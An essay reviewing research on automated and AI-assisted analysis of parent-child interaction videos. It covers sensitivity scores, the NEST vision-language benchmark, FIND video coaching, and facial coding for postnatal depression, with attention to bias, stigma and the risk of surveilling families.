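*Survey of Automated Methods for Nonverbal Behavior Analysis in Parent-Child Interactions* (Karaca, Salah and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps from video to score. Software measures each person's face, movements and voice, then combines them into measures of the pair, such as how close together they are or how well their movements are synchronised. A final step turns these into a label such as "quality of interaction" or "attachment style". Karaca and colleagues note that concepts like attachment style are too complex to measure directly and require expert interpretation, so the judgement of the parent enters at this last step.

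Guerrerio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of the Quality of Parent-Child Interactions with Multimodal Behavioral Features*, tried to make this step easier to understand. Earlier models had predicted experts' ratings of parents from many small measurements, which gave psychologists little insight into the result. Guerrerio and colleagues grouped the measurements into nine categories of behaviour and used a statistical method to pick out a few from each category that vary together. They then linked these behaviours to the experts' ratings using causal discovery, which looks for patterns in the data that would fit one thing causing another.

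An explanation like this could make feedback more useful, because a parent can do more with "you often spoke before your child had finished" than with a low score. But it explains what leads experts to give a rating, which may differ from what helps the child. If the experts favour talkative parents, the method could correctly find that talking raises the rating, and a quiet parent would get a clear explanation of a biased score. Causal discovery also depends on assumptions about variables the researchers didn't measure.

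Some labels would be hard for a parent to hear, even if explained well. *Towards Automated Annotation of Infant-Caregiver Engagement Phases with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Withanage Don, Schiller and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to label moments in 92 recordings of mothers and babies. Under its scheme, a crying baby is in "protest", a type of "negative engagement". Caregivers also have a "negative engagement" category, divided into "withdrawn", "intrusive" and "hostile". Like "sad", "protest" suggests a cause, and the obvious one in these videos is the mother.

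Human annotators applied the scheme fairly consistently, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.82 for the babies and 0.72 to 0.73 for the mothers. The labels can still mislead someone who doesn't know how the researchers made the video. For two of the six minutes, they asked each mother to keep a neutral face and not speak or gesture, to see how the baby reacted. The label "withdrawn" covers a silent mother with an expressionless face, so a mother who followed these instructions could fit the description.

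### How well the scores predict development

Sensitivity scores would be hard to defend if they had no connection with how children fare. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, do find a connection:

| What researchers compared with parental sensitivity | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Children's language and cognitive skills | 0.25 to 0.27 | 6% to 7% |
| Children's emotional and behavioural problems | −0.08 to −0.14 | 1% to 2% |

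A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Squaring it gives the proportion of variation that the two measures share. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that about 59% of parents with above-average sensitivity have a child with above-average language, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. That difference is useful for a programme serving thousands of families, but it is a weak basis for predicting how one child will develop.

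*A contribution to the Italian validation of the Parenting Interaction with Children* reports that higher PICCOLO scores in a child's first three years predicted better academic results at age 11. The editor's note on Ainsworth's scales describes the link between mothers' behaviour and attachment as modest across studies, but adds that researchers who followed Ainsworth's method of long observation in varied situations found much stronger links. Short videos may therefore explain some of the weakness of the link in other studies.

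The English study of the NICHD scales gave weaker results. Overall sensitivity had no clear relationship with the babies' communication, problem-solving, social skills or socio-emotional problems. When the researchers looked at each activity separately, lower sensitivity while changing the baby's clothes was associated with more socio-emotional problems. Adding this score explained about 3% more of the variation in those problems.

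This result has a plausible explanation. The clothes change upset more babies than the other activities did, and other research suggests that parents' responses to distress matter more for emotional development than their responses at calmer times. But the researchers compared sensitivity in three activities with four measures of development, and twelve independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual significance threshold. The parents also reported their children's development themselves, at the same time as the filming, so the result can't show that sensitivity affected development.

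None of these correlations establishes cause. Parents and children share genes, income and housing, and an easy baby may make it easier for a parent to be sensitive.

### Whether sensitivity is universal

Most research on sensitivity comes from Western cities. The psychologist Judi Mesman and colleagues argue that observers can still recognise it anywhere if they use the right scale. *Video observations of sensitive caregiving "off the beaten track"* makes this case and introduces seven studies from Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Peru, South Africa and Yemen.

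The argument depends on Ainsworth's scale having no list of required behaviours. A caregiver can respond to a baby by talking, touching or shifting the baby to the other hip. Many later instruments reward particular behaviours, such as smiling, teaching and talking, which are less common between parents and babies in many non-Western communities. In many places, adults rarely play with children and instead spend time with them while washing, cooking or looking after animals. In Mesman's view, an observer can judge whether a parent does any of these things with the child's needs in mind.

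Heidi Keller, a developmental psychologist, and colleagues argue that sensitivity, as attachment researchers define it, reflects a Western middle-class ideal rather than a universal one. In this ideal, one adult watches for a baby's signals and follows the baby's lead. Elsewhere, several people may share a baby's care, and good caregivers may be expected to anticipate needs or direct the baby instead of waiting for a signal. Scoring these caregivers for sensitivity treats one group's parenting as the norm and other good care as a deficit.

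Ainsworth's own wording gives this criticism some support. On a companion scale, mothers who are constantly "instructing, training, eliciting, directing, controlling" score low because they are seen as not respecting the baby as a separate and autonomous person. Many parents would agree with that judgement, but where people expect adults to train babies, a mother whom her neighbours admire could score low.

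Mesman and others who defend the scale can reply that sensitivity includes more than following a baby's lead, since Ainsworth allowed for refusals and compromises. Researchers have also found that sensitivity varies widely within non-Western communities, and that this variation is meaningfully related to characteristics of caregivers and children. These findings would be less likely if the scale measured only how Western a parent was. The seven studies also involved local researchers from design to writing, partly so that they could explain behaviour that outsiders might misread.

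But several of the studies are very small. The Kenyan one included seven families, the Peruvian one twelve and the Brazilian one 22 mothers. They can show that observers are able to apply the scale in these places, but they provide little evidence that a low score predicts the same problems for children there as in the Netherlands or the United States. Average scores also differ between communities, which the introduction links to affluence and the availability of social and emotional resources. Another explanation, based on Keller's argument, is that some communities score lower because the scale fits them less well.

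The dispute also matters for automation, because the concrete items that AI handles best, such as whether a parent names objects, are the ones most likely to favour a particular style of parenting. Ainsworth's scale is more adaptable across cultures, but only because it relies so heavily on the observer's inference. A developer who drops "warmth" and keeps "talking" and "smiling" may get a more reliable system that is less fair to quiet parents. In some of the videos, women wore veils, and observers could only sometimes detect a smile from the movement of the eyes, which a program that relied on mouths would have missed.

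In the original US research on PICCOLO, observers' ethnicity seems to have made little difference to scores overall. Total scores given by observers of different ethnicities had a correlation of 0.80, slightly above the 0.77 for pairs of observers in general. The correlation was somewhat lower than usual for responsiveness (0.68 compared with 0.76) and encouragement (0.66 compared with 0.73). However, the observers had all learned the same manual, so they might also share its assumptions.

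### How judgement affects whether parents seek help

There is better evidence of stigma among parents judged by schools, relatives and services than among parents scored by software. For *The Moral Gaze*, Maynard and Blake-Holmes (2025) interviewed 24 parents in southern England who had previously received support from children's services, for reasons that included difficult behaviour, mental illness and domestic abuse. Moral or social judgement came up in 21 of the interviews. The parents had felt judged mainly by schools and their own families. They tended to fear judgement from social workers more than they reported experiencing it.

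Some parents accepted help because they feared being judged. Rosie went on a parenting course because she expected to be "deemed unfit" if she refused, and she thought many other parents went for the same reason.

 

Fear of judgement also made parents less open. Several avoided their child's school or their relatives, and some hid problems. Parents who found support without judgement, often in groups with other parents, said they became more confident and more willing to admit further difficulties. Maynard and Blake-Holmes consider this openness crucial for protecting children, because services can't help with problems that parents conceal. A scoring system that made parents feel judged could therefore make the families it was meant to identify harder to reach.

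The interviews also show that a label for a child can become a judgement of the parent. Esther's relatives called her son "naughty" and told her that his behaviour was her fault. Jess received 15 to 20 texts a day from her child's school, and calls describing the children as "unmanageable". Most parents took judgements of their child's behaviour as judgements of their parenting, although they drew more of a distinction between the two themselves.

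This is evidence of stigma as parents experienced it, and the researchers accepted their accounts without checking them. All the participants were White, only one was a father, and the researchers reached them through an early-help service. None of them was describing a score from an AI system, so harm from automated labels is a reasonable fear that this evidence doesn't confirm.

Interviews also can't separate the effect of a word like "naughty" from the speaker's tone or the history behind it. An experiment could do this by showing everyone the same clip of a parent and a wailing baby, with a caption chosen at random: "crying", "sad", "negative emotion" or nothing. Viewers would rate the parent's warmth and say whether they thought the family needed help. Because only the caption would vary, any consistent difference in the ratings would come from the label.

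## Labelling what parent and child do before judging it

A model can describe what a parent and child do without scoring either of them. Stanford University's NEST benchmark, published in November 2026, is a fixed set of questions with known answers that developers use to compare how well vision-language models do this. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which pairs 1,208 short video clips with 14,024 questions about where people are, what each person does and how others react. No question is about whether a parent is warm or whether the pair are "engaged".

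Huynh and colleagues avoid words like "engagement" because experts disagree about what they mean, and because a wrong answer about engagement doesn't show which signal the model missed. The Uruguayan test of parent scoring gives another reason to start with concrete behaviour, because the main predictor of the AI's errors was how much inference an item required.

### Four levels of question

Each clip lasts about 12 seconds. Most come from CHILDES, an archive of recordings from research on child language. The rest come from YouTube and from FIND, a programme that coaches parents using videos of themselves. The questions have four levels:

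- Context: people's ages, the place and the main activity
- Behaviour: where people are looking, and what one of them does during a particular few seconds
- Interaction: whether one person responded to another, how they responded, or what prompted the response
- Open description: an account of the interaction in the model's own words

Trained research assistants watched the clips without sound so that they would base their labels on what they could see. Software drew a coloured box around each person's head, and the assistants wrote "person red" or "person green" instead of "mother" or "daughter". They first checked who was looking at whom or what, then recorded the context. Next they described a facial expression and up to three actions, with start and end times, and decided whether one action was a reaction to another. A second person reviewed every annotation. Four people labelled 64 clips,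 and their agreement (alpha) on categories such as age and shared attention was between 0.66 and 0.86.

In 265 clips, roughly a fifth of the total, one person acts and the other doesn't visibly react, or nothing notable happens. For example, a caregiver holds out a toy while the child keeps looking elsewhere. Without such clips, a model could score well by always predicting that people respond to each other. The label "no reaction" also assigns no blame, since it doesn't imply that the child is withdrawn or that the caregiver's offer was badly timed.

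### How the models did

Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download, had the best overall score. The last column shows its score when given the questions without the video.

| Level | People | Best model | Best model without video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 82.1% | 88.5% | 54.8% |
| Behaviour | 92.4% | 73.7% | 35.4% |
| Interaction | 86.5% | 65.8% | 42.0% |
| Overall | 87.5% | 76.0% | 44.1% |

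The comparison with people is approximate because five experts who already knew the tasks answered a sample of 664 questions, whereas the models answered every multiple-choice question about the publicly available clips. The model's lead on context comes mainly from questions about the main activity, where the experts matched the official answer only 68% of the time. The experts were ahead by about 19 percentage points on behaviour and about 21 on interaction.

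Some of the model's success at explaining reactions came from guessing. It correctly identified what had prompted a reaction 76.7% of the time with the video and 60.5% without it, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that guesses the usual cause of a child's crying could wrongly attribute the crying in a particular family to something the parent did.

The models were worse at identifying brief actions, with a median accuracy of about 44% for actions lasting less than a second and 60% for those lasting at least five seconds. A parent's response to a baby can be a glance or a quick touch, which a model may miss. On average, the models detected 54% to 57% of reactions between adults and children. If a parent responded every time, a program that missed this many reactions would measure a response rate of about 55%.

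Huynh and colleagues tested 17 models, including small commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini, but none was among the strongest available in December 2026. The strongest models may well have scored higher.

### Describing parents' supportive moments

Filming Interactions to Nurture Development (FIND) shows parents only examples of their own supportive behaviour. *Promoting Healthy Child Development via a Two-Generation Translational Neuroscience Framework* (Fisher, Frenkel and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical course of ten weekly meetings, which alternate between filming and coaching. Before each coaching session, an editor picks three short clips. The coach and parent watch each clip three times, and on the second viewing the coach goes through it frame by frame.

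The coaching centres on "serve and return", a tennis metaphor for exchanges between children and adults. A child serves by looking at something, making a sound or doing something, and the adult returns the serve by responding supportively. Fisher and colleagues divide this into five elements:

- sharing the child's focus
- supporting and encouraging the child
- naming what the child sees, does or feels
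- taking turns back and forth
- ending one exchange and beginning another

Under the third element, a parent might return a serve by saying "you're sad". The emotion word can be useful even if the parent has guessed wrong, because it helps the child learn to talk about feelings and nobody stores it as a fact about the child.

The editors' time is the main obstacle to offering FIND to more families. Huynh and colleagues therefore tested whether two downloadable models could draft the descriptions for clips that editors had already chosen. They gave the models a definition of serve and return and a description of one half of the exchange, such as what the child did. The models then had to write a sentence about the other half, such as how the adult responded.

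The models did badly, with recall (the share of the human description that theirs also covered) between 10.5% and 15.6% from silent video. Adding sound raised the larger model's recall by 13.5 percentage points for adults' returns, but only 2.9 points for children's serves. If such a model also helped choose the clips, it might favour parents who respond in words.

The automatic scoring was probably a little too strict. When people checked 31 of the larger model's descriptions of other NEST clips, they put its recall at 24.7%, compared with 17.4% from the automatic score. Either way, the model left out most of what happened. GPT-5 mini scored 43.8% on the public clips, twice the larger model's score, but Huynh and colleagues didn't test it on FIND's videos because that would have meant sending private recordings of families to an outside company.

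Extra training on 485 clips with human descriptions raised one smaller model's recall on NEST's open descriptions from 11% to 23%. After the training, it wrote "points at a black bag" where it might previously have written "interacting". The same training didn't improve the largest model, so a lack of suitable vocabulary explains only part of the problem.

### When experts see the same thing and judge it differently

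NEST includes no judgement of quality. In *Towards Aligning Multimodal LLMs with Human Experts*, Shi and Choo (2026) added judgement as a separate step. They worked with three speech-language pathologists, who assess and treat communication difficulties. Each expert watched 25 YouTube videos of parents and children, most of them demonstrations by practitioners, and marked where the child's joint attention was strong or poor. Joint attention means sharing interest in something with another person, for example by looking from a toy to a parent and back. Shi and Choo then divided the videos into 638 five-second segments and counted anything unmarked as "moderate".

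In the observation step, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro described each person's gaze, actions and sounds in short factual sentences, such as "The child stared at the blocks." Two members of the research team checked these sentences against the videos. Average accuracy was 86% for gaze, 87% for sounds and 88% for actions. The two checkers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92, but checking a sentence is easier than writing one, and two people describing the same segment from scratch might mention quite different things.

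In the judgement step, a second model, GPT-4.1, read the descriptions and labelled every segment "strong", "moderate" or "poor". The researchers had first corrected the errors in the descriptions, so a fully automatic system would probably do worse. Given examples of the experts' labels from other videos, GPT-4.1 matched the majority of experts on 64% of segments, with a kappa of 0.26. A program that always answered "moderate" would have matched them on 76%, but with a kappa of 0.

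"Poor" was the least reliable label and the most likely to worry a parent. At least two experts agreed on it for only ten segments, and about 24 of every 25 segments that the model labelled "poor" were not among those ten.

The experts agreed little with one another (alpha = 0.19). In one segment, a child pointed to a toy lion without speaking. One expert rated this "strong" because the child had looked and pointed, another rated it "poor" because the gesture seemed mechanical, and the third chose "moderate". The experts differed over what joint attention requires, so a more accurate description of the pointing wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

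Shi and Choo say the experts agreed more closely on what they observed, but the evidence for this is limited. Although all three experts relied on gaze, action and sound, Shi and Choo didn't measure whether the experts would describe a given segment the same way. The figures are also rough at best, because the study had only three experts and few spontaneous family videos.

Keeping the description separate from the judgement still makes the judgement easier to dispute. Suppose a clinician writes that a child kept looking at a toy train while the parent asked a question, and then rates the child's joint attention as "poor". The parent or another clinician can accept the description and dispute the rating. If the record contained only the rating, they would have little basis for disputing it.

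### What observable labels can still imply

One of NEST's sample questions is why "person red" cries. All four possible answers name something that "person green" did, such as moving a toy helmet away. "Cry" is a behaviour label, but the only causes offered are another person's actions, with no option for a tired child or an unknown cause. Even when each action has a plain label, someone can link them in a way that implies fault.

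Questions about causes are useful because a model that can list actions but can't connect them doesn't understand the exchange. Three experts answered a small sample of these questions fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.73. Their agreement shows that viewers interpret the clips similarly, but it can't show why a child cried, especially when the reason may lie outside a 12-second clip.

Annotating without sound keeps the labels tied to visible behaviour and makes it harder for a model to answer from the dialogue alone, but it has a similar drawback. An annotator watching silent video would see no reaction from a parent who answers a crying baby by calling "I'm coming" from the next room. Huynh and colleagues found that adding sound improved the models' accuracy by only about one percentage point. The gain was small partly because annotators who heard nothing had supplied the correct answers.

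Huynh and colleagues also used gaze to select most of the clips. Software checked the original videos every five seconds for moments when people seemed to be looking at each other or at the same thing. The researchers cut clips around these moments, then took another 20% of clips from moments that didn't meet the rule. (This 20% is a separate figure from the count of clips without a reaction, although the two groups may overlap.) Families who interact mainly through touch or voice are therefore likely to appear less often. A baby on a parent's back, for example, may get plenty of attention without much eye contact.

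Gaze is nevertheless a sensible way to find interactions. Parents and children use it to coordinate from infancy, and viewers can see it without hearing the conversation. Clips chosen at random from long home recordings would often show no interaction, which would waste the annotators' time. Once annotators had a clip, they could also record touches and gestures. Most importantly, NEST grades models, so no family gets a lower score for making less eye contact.

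That last defence would fail if developers trained a model mainly on such clips and then used it to count interactions in people's homes. The model would have seen fewer examples of other styles and might miss them. Huynh and colleagues warn that better models could make surveillance of families easier, and that a good NEST score alone doesn't justify using a model in clinical or developmental assessments. They released the annotations under a non-commercial licence but acknowledge that they can't control how others use them.

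### Whether "serve and return" is neutral

In the serve-and-return model, the child starts and the adult follows. A parent who feeds a baby before it is hungry, or decides to teach a toddler a song, may be giving good care without returning a serve. Critics of sensitivity scales similarly object that following the baby's lead is a Western middle-class ideal. The metaphor can also imply that a parent who doesn't respond has failed, because in tennis a player who doesn't return a serve loses the point.

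NEST depends less on this ideal, since its questions cover both adults and children who act first. But the two projects are closely connected. Philip Fisher, who developed FIND, co-wrote the NEST paper, and FIND experts helped to design its labels.

Serve and return has two main advantages over a label such as "sensitive". Parents can understand it without training in psychology, and it directs their attention to specific moments instead of their character. A return can take many forms, including a word, a look or an offer of help. The idea has some research support, as earlier studies link back-and-forth exchanges with children's language development.

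The evidence that FIND works by increasing these exchanges is weaker. *Evaluating Dyadic Interactions as a Mechanism Driving Caregiver and Child Outcomes* (Imhof, 2025) analysed videos from a randomised trial of the programme. The number of conversational turns between parents and children didn't change significantly, and it wasn't significantly related to the children's language. Parents followed their child's lead somewhat more after FIND, but the increase was only marginally significant. Fisher chaired Imhof's dissertation committee, so hostility to the programme is unlikely to explain these findings.

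FIND may still help families in other ways. The Stanford Center on Early Childhood's *Impact and Research* page reports that randomised trials have found improvements in children's language and parents' confidence, and lower stress among adults. Imhof's results do not show how the programme produces these benefits.

It is also unclear how well FIND works across cultures. *An Integrated Review of Findings from the Early Head Start University Partnerships* (Senehi, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that parenting programmes for low-income US families generally have modest effects, which vary with ethnicity and family circumstances. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Filming Interactions to Nurture Development in Rural China*, researchers had not evaluated FIND in a non-Western, low-income setting when they planned their trial in Chinese villages.

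One way to adapt the idea may be to use local footage, as a project in Lima did. For *Proof of concept of the Universal Baby video innovation*, a local team filmed responsive exchanges between parents and children in the area and used the footage in coaching videos. The 16 caregivers who received the videos responded enthusiastically. Local footage shows parents familiar ways of caring for a child, but someone still has to decide which exchanges are good enough to include.

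### The case for showing only strengths

Showing parents only their strengths is also a value choice, because an editor decides which moments count as supportive and leaves out the rest. A parent who often overlooks a child's distress could complete the programme without anyone pointing this out. The finished film would also mislead a court or caseworker who took it as a fair sample of life at home.

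Fisher and colleagues argue that drawing attention to parents' failings can make those already under strain feel like failures, which could worsen depression or substance use and cause some to drop out. The English interviews about children's services support part of this argument, since parents who felt judged sometimes hid their problems.

*The Value of Mechanistic Experiments to Target the Shared Neural Circuitry* adds that almost all parents, including those at highest risk, already respond to their children some of the time, so the coach doesn't have to invent praise. The clips show things the parent really did, to help the parent notice them and do them more often. A film made for this purpose doesn't need to be representative, as long as nobody later uses it to assess the family.

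*“VID-KIDS” Video-Feedback Interaction Guidance for Depressed Mothers and Their Infants* reports on a trial of video coaching with 140 mothers, some of whom had three sessions with a nurse to promote serve and return. The quality of the coached mothers' interactions with their babies improved by a moderate to large amount, and the improvement was still present two months later. The trial found no significant effect on the mothers' depression or the babies' development.

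Because the other mothers received standard care, the trial couldn't show whether praise works better than correction. Researchers could test this by filming and coaching two groups of parents in the same way, except that the coaches in one group would also point out missed signals. They could then compare how many parents dropped out, how confident the rest felt and how often they noticed their child's distress.

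## Reading mothers' faces for signs of depression

Postnatal depression affects 12% to 20% of mothers, according to *Use of Online Forums for Perinatal Mental Illness, Stigma, and Disclosure*. About half of women with a mental illness during pregnancy or the year after birth get no professional treatment, even though they see health workers regularly. Some researchers hope software could find more of these women by labelling their facial expressions. But so far, software has done badly at recognising negative expressions in home video, and mothers with depression don't always look sad.

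### Testing the software on home video

Burgess, Culpin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software*, compared FaceReader, a commercial program, with human coders. They used 65 videos of 13 fathers and 14 mothers from Children of the 90s, a long-running Bristol study. Parents and babies wore small head cameras while eating or playing at home with no researcher in the room, and the baby's camera filmed the parent's face.

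FaceReader scores the intensity of eight expressions, including "happy" and "sad", from 0 to 1 in every frame. The human coders used a different list that included two labels designed for parents. "Mock surprise" is a playful, exaggerated gasp. "Woe face" is a look of concern, with pursed lips and a slightly downturned mouth, that parents usually make when a baby is upset.

To compare the two lists, the researchers merged most of the labels into four: positive, neutral, negative and surprise. They put FaceReader's "sad" under "negative", together with anger, fear, disgust and contempt. "Woe face" had no equivalent in FaceReader, so they left it out.

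The coders could see the parent's face in a little under half of the seven hours of usable video. FaceReader found a face in only a quarter of that time, which left about 50 minutes to analyse. Dim rooms, glasses, fringes and blurred footage caused problems, and FaceReader can't process a face turned more than 40 degrees away. The missing moments may differ from the rest, because a parent who is lifting or cuddling an upset baby is probably hard to film from the baby's forehead. Better cameras would help with part of this. *Identifying stakeholder priorities in use of wearable cameras for researching parent-child interactions* (Skinner, Costantini and colleagues, 2023) found that a newer model with a wider view cut the time faces were out of view by 75%.

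Burgess and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict the coders' labels from FaceReader's eight intensities. They tested each model on a parent whose videos it hadn't been trained on.

| Label | Share of frames, according to the coders | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31% | 76% | 69% |
| Neutral | 62% | 68% | 62% |
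| Negative | 4% | 54% | 96% |
| Surprise | 3% | 80% | 97% |

The last column is a harsh comparison for the rare labels, because a program that never answers "negative" can score high accuracy and still be useless for finding distress. The researchers gave rare expressions more weight, which lowers accuracy somewhat, but this did little to help the model for negative expressions. It detected about half of the negative frames and wrongly flagged about half of the others, roughly what random guessing would achieve.

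FaceReader's own labels were no better for this purpose. In one published table, they match the coders' labels on just 22% of frames, mainly because FaceReader labelled nearly all neutral faces positive. Burgess and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards positive labels. The table may instead contain a mistake, because it also shows FaceReader labelling 29% of positive faces neutral but only 1% of neutral ones. If the "positive" and "neutral" headings were swapped, the true agreement would be 67%, with a kappa of about 0.27. Either way, FaceReader labelled only 6% of the negative frames negative.

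### The hope of spotting depression early

A University of Bristol press release, republished by Medical Xpress as *Software can detect hidden and complex emotions in parents* (2023), presented the results more optimistically. Romana Burgess said in the release that analysing faces at home could change how we detect early signs of postnatal depression, and that parents with depression might show "more sad expressions and less happy facial expressions".

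This hypothesis is reasonable, but the 2023 study couldn't test it because the researchers didn't compare the expressions with any measure of depression and had merged "sad" with four other expressions. The press release states that their methods can accurately predict human judgements of parents' expressions. That claim is fair for positive expressions but not for negative ones, which matter more if the aim is to find distress.

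Burgess also said someone can be "5% sad or 10% happy" according to the algorithms. FaceReader's intensities describe how strongly a face shows an expression, so a reading of 0.05 for "sad" doesn't measure how sad the person is.

The software is easier to justify as a research tool. Coders had to slow the videos down and label every moment by hand, which limits how many families a team can study. A program that counts smiles fairly well could save much of that work. Burgess's doctoral thesis, *An examination of contemporary and computational techniques* (2024), recommends combining automated and manual coding. It also calls automated facial coding a valid approach, but that claim is hard to accept for negative expressions.

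### Whether depressed parents look sadder

Some evidence supports Burgess's hypothesis. A review, *Exposure to Parents’ Negative Emotions as a Developmental Pathway*, reports that parents with depression show their babies fewer positive expressions and more negative or flat ones. In *Facial Expressions Track Depressive Symptoms in Old Age*, older adults with more depressive symptoms smiled less while watching emotional videos and made more of the brow movements associated with sadness.

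Other research suggests that sadness is the wrong sign to look for. *Digital Phenotyping for Differential Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode* describes studies in which people with severe symptoms smiled less and showed more contempt. The review attributes this to depression reducing expressions that invite contact and increasing those that keep others at a distance. Smiling also varied by type of depression in *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony*, where people with melancholic depression used their smiling muscles less while watching a stand-up comedian than people with non-melancholic depression did.

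The most relevant later study is *Longitudinal associations between parental mental health and the duration of visual attention* (2025), which used 142 home videos from 97 families in the Bristol cohort. Trained people labelled the expressions without knowing the parents' mental health scores. Parents reported their own depressive symptoms on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a ten-question form. Some parents had no score, and nearly all the available scores dated from pregnancy.

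Parents with more depressive symptoms spent less time showing "woe face", and probably "mock surprise" too. They may also have spent longer showing negative expressions, but the uncertainty range included the possibility of no difference. The researchers had predicted that these parents would smile less, but they don't report such a link. The babies of these parents smiled slightly more, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

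These results are tentative. The parents' symptoms were generally mild and could have changed in the months before filming. Only about a third of the parents invited had supplied any video, so those who were struggling most may be missing. The size of the effect on "woe face" is hard to believe. By the researchers' conversion, a typical difference in symptoms would reduce "woe face" by about a minute in a five-minute video, but "woe face" took up less than 1% of the time in the 2023 videos.

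If the 2025 study is right to link the "woe face" with fewer depressive symptoms, though, that is a problem for the label "sad". A woe face has a downturned mouth, so software with no label for it might well label it "sad". Nobody has tested what FaceReader does with these faces, but if it does label them "sad", its output would make a mother who winces in sympathy with her crying baby look more depressed.

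### Smiling while distressed

Many mothers with depression hide it, which researchers and mothers often call wearing a mask. About half of the women interviewed for *Insecure Attachment and Other Help-Seeking Barriers among Women Depressed Postpartum* described a strong drive to keep up appearances. According to interviews reported in the University of Adelaide's *Lifting the mask on postnatal depression* (2005), putting on a constant smile had delayed diagnosis and treatment.

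Masking makes the label "happy" unreliable, and better cameras can't fix this. If a distressed mother smiles convincingly, human coders will label her face positive, and a model trained on their labels will reproduce the error.

Rebecca Pearson, who led the Bristol project, also mentions masking in the press release, but as a reason to use the software. She suggests it could pick up subtle combinations of emotions that people miss, such as sadness and joy. That might be possible, but a model would need to learn from something other than observers' opinions, such as the results of clinical interviews.

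Some evidence suggests that masked smiles look different. *Behind the Smile* (Dust, Levitt and Matarić, 2024) analysed 94 recordings of mothers in Los Angeles playing with their babies for about three minutes. Mothers with worse scores for depression, stress and similar difficulties tended to have larger smiles that took longer to form and fade, and this pattern became stronger as the play went on. Earlier research associates these features with deliberate smiles. The researchers interpret the pattern as emotional labour, which means managing your own expression for someone else's benefit.

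The differences were small. Depression scores explained 3% to 6% of the variation in the smile features they were significantly related to. The analysis also treated each smile as a separate piece of evidence, although many came from the same mother, so it probably overstates how certain the results are. A deliberate smile also doesn't necessarily hide what a mother feels. Mothers' smiles looked more deliberate when their babies were 12 months old than at six months, perhaps because older babies are more sociable.

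A program that only counted smiles could miss this pattern or misclassify it as a sign of good health. Dust and colleagues write that nobody should use their findings for surveillance or diagnosis, and they have withheld their models to prevent such uses.

### From a sad face to a poor parent

The evidence is weaker than it seems for inferring that a mother is depressed from repeated "sad" labels in her video log, and for then inferring from depression that she isn't caring well for her baby.

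Research on faces mostly compares groups. Depressed mothers may look sad more often on average, but most mothers aren't depressed, and they look sad for many other reasons, including tiredness and concern for the baby. Many of the sad faces that software detects would therefore belong to mothers without depression.

Depression seems to affect how some mothers interact with their babies, but the average effect is small. *Effects of Maternal Depression and Sensitivity on Infant Emotion Regulation* compared 60 mothers with clinical depression and 60 without. The depressed mothers scored lower for sensitivity, but depression explained only 3.4% of the variation in scores. In a random pair of one mother from each group, the depressed mother would have the lower score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if depression made no difference. *Links between maternal postpartum depressive symptoms,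 maternal distress, infant gender and sensitivity*, a study of a high-risk group, found no link, though its researchers thought their choice of measures might explain this.

*Maternal perinatal depression and infant self-regulation*, a meta-analysis of 193 results, found a similarly small association between mothers' depression and babies' difficulty in regulating themselves. This is a good reason to offer support to depressed mothers as a group, but the association is too weak to infer from a diagnosis, let alone a facial expression, that a particular mother is doing badly.

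### Why mothers don't disclose depression

Many mothers expect other people to take signs of depression as evidence that they are bad mothers. City, University of London's *Fear of being seen as a bad mother prevents women seeking help* (2017) describes a review of 24 UK studies. The review identified three main barriers to getting help: not recognising the problem, the influence of healthcare professionals, and stigma.

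In a BabyCentre poll reported in Nursery Today's *BabyCentre survey reveals maternal mental health struggles* (2025), six in ten mothers said they talked themselves out of seeking help because they feared being judged. Polls like this may attract mothers who have struggled, so the true figure could be lower. More careful studies have measured how honest women are about mental health concerns. In the Australian Longitudinal Study on Women's Health (2024), 11% to 21% of women had not always been honest about them. This is consistent with *Pregnant Women's Views on the Feasibility and Acceptability*, in which 79% of 460 pregnant women said they could be completely honest if asked about their mental health.

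Some mothers in *Suffering in silence* worried that they would lose custody of their children if they mentioned depressive symptoms, and one said that this had happened to a friend. In the US study *Experiences of postpartum mental health sequelae among black and biracial women*, one mother had answered a screening questionnaire dishonestly because she feared child protective services. Another said that her sister was eventually hospitalised after reporting symptoms, and that the sister's child went into state custody. One participant thought that mothers were more likely to be reported if they were Black or biracial.

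These accounts show that the fear is real and affects what mothers tell professionals, but small interview studies can't show how common it is or how often disclosure leads to a child's removal. Besides the general judgement that parents report from schools and relatives, some testimony describes stigma directly. A mother in *iCARE Self-Guided Digital Intervention for Postpartum Depression in Danish Mothers* said that when she told people how bad she felt, they "wondered if I could look after my child". After that, she no longer wanted to talk.

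Disclosure can also go well. *A Thematic Analysis of Stigma and Disclosure for Perinatal Depression* studied an online forum where many women feared that a doctor would think they were unfit mothers. Most replies were reassuring, and half of the women who had not yet told a professional, 15 in all, later wrote that they had sought help.

A mother can choose how much to reveal on a questionnaire, but software that labels her face takes away that choice. This might help a mother who can't find the words, but it would alarm one who is afraid of social services. It could also lead mothers to hide their feelings more. *Parenting and Serious Mental Illness (SMI)*, a review of interview studies, reports that parents found it exhausting to hide their difficulties from people with power over them, particularly when they had to prove themselves to child protection services. If face labelling leads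 to more of this hiding, the labels would be least reliable in the cases where a mistake could do most harm. The Bristol volunteers, who wore cameras for research, had much less to lose if they were seen frowning.

### The cost of missed depression and what questionnaires achieve

Undetected depression is dangerous. Tommy's (2024), a UK pregnancy charity, cites national data showing that mental health causes account for nearly 40% of women's deaths between six weeks and a year after pregnancy. Suicide is the leading direct cause of death in that period. In a survey by NCT (2017), a UK charity for parents, health professionals had missed 42% of new mothers' mental health problems.

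A short questionnaire can find many women whom staff overlook. In *Quality of perinatal depression care in primary care setting in Nigeria*, researchers gave the Edinburgh questionnaire to 2,989 pregnant women, and 218 scored high enough to suggest depression. Clinic staff had identified only three of them. A high score isn't a diagnosis, but false positives alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

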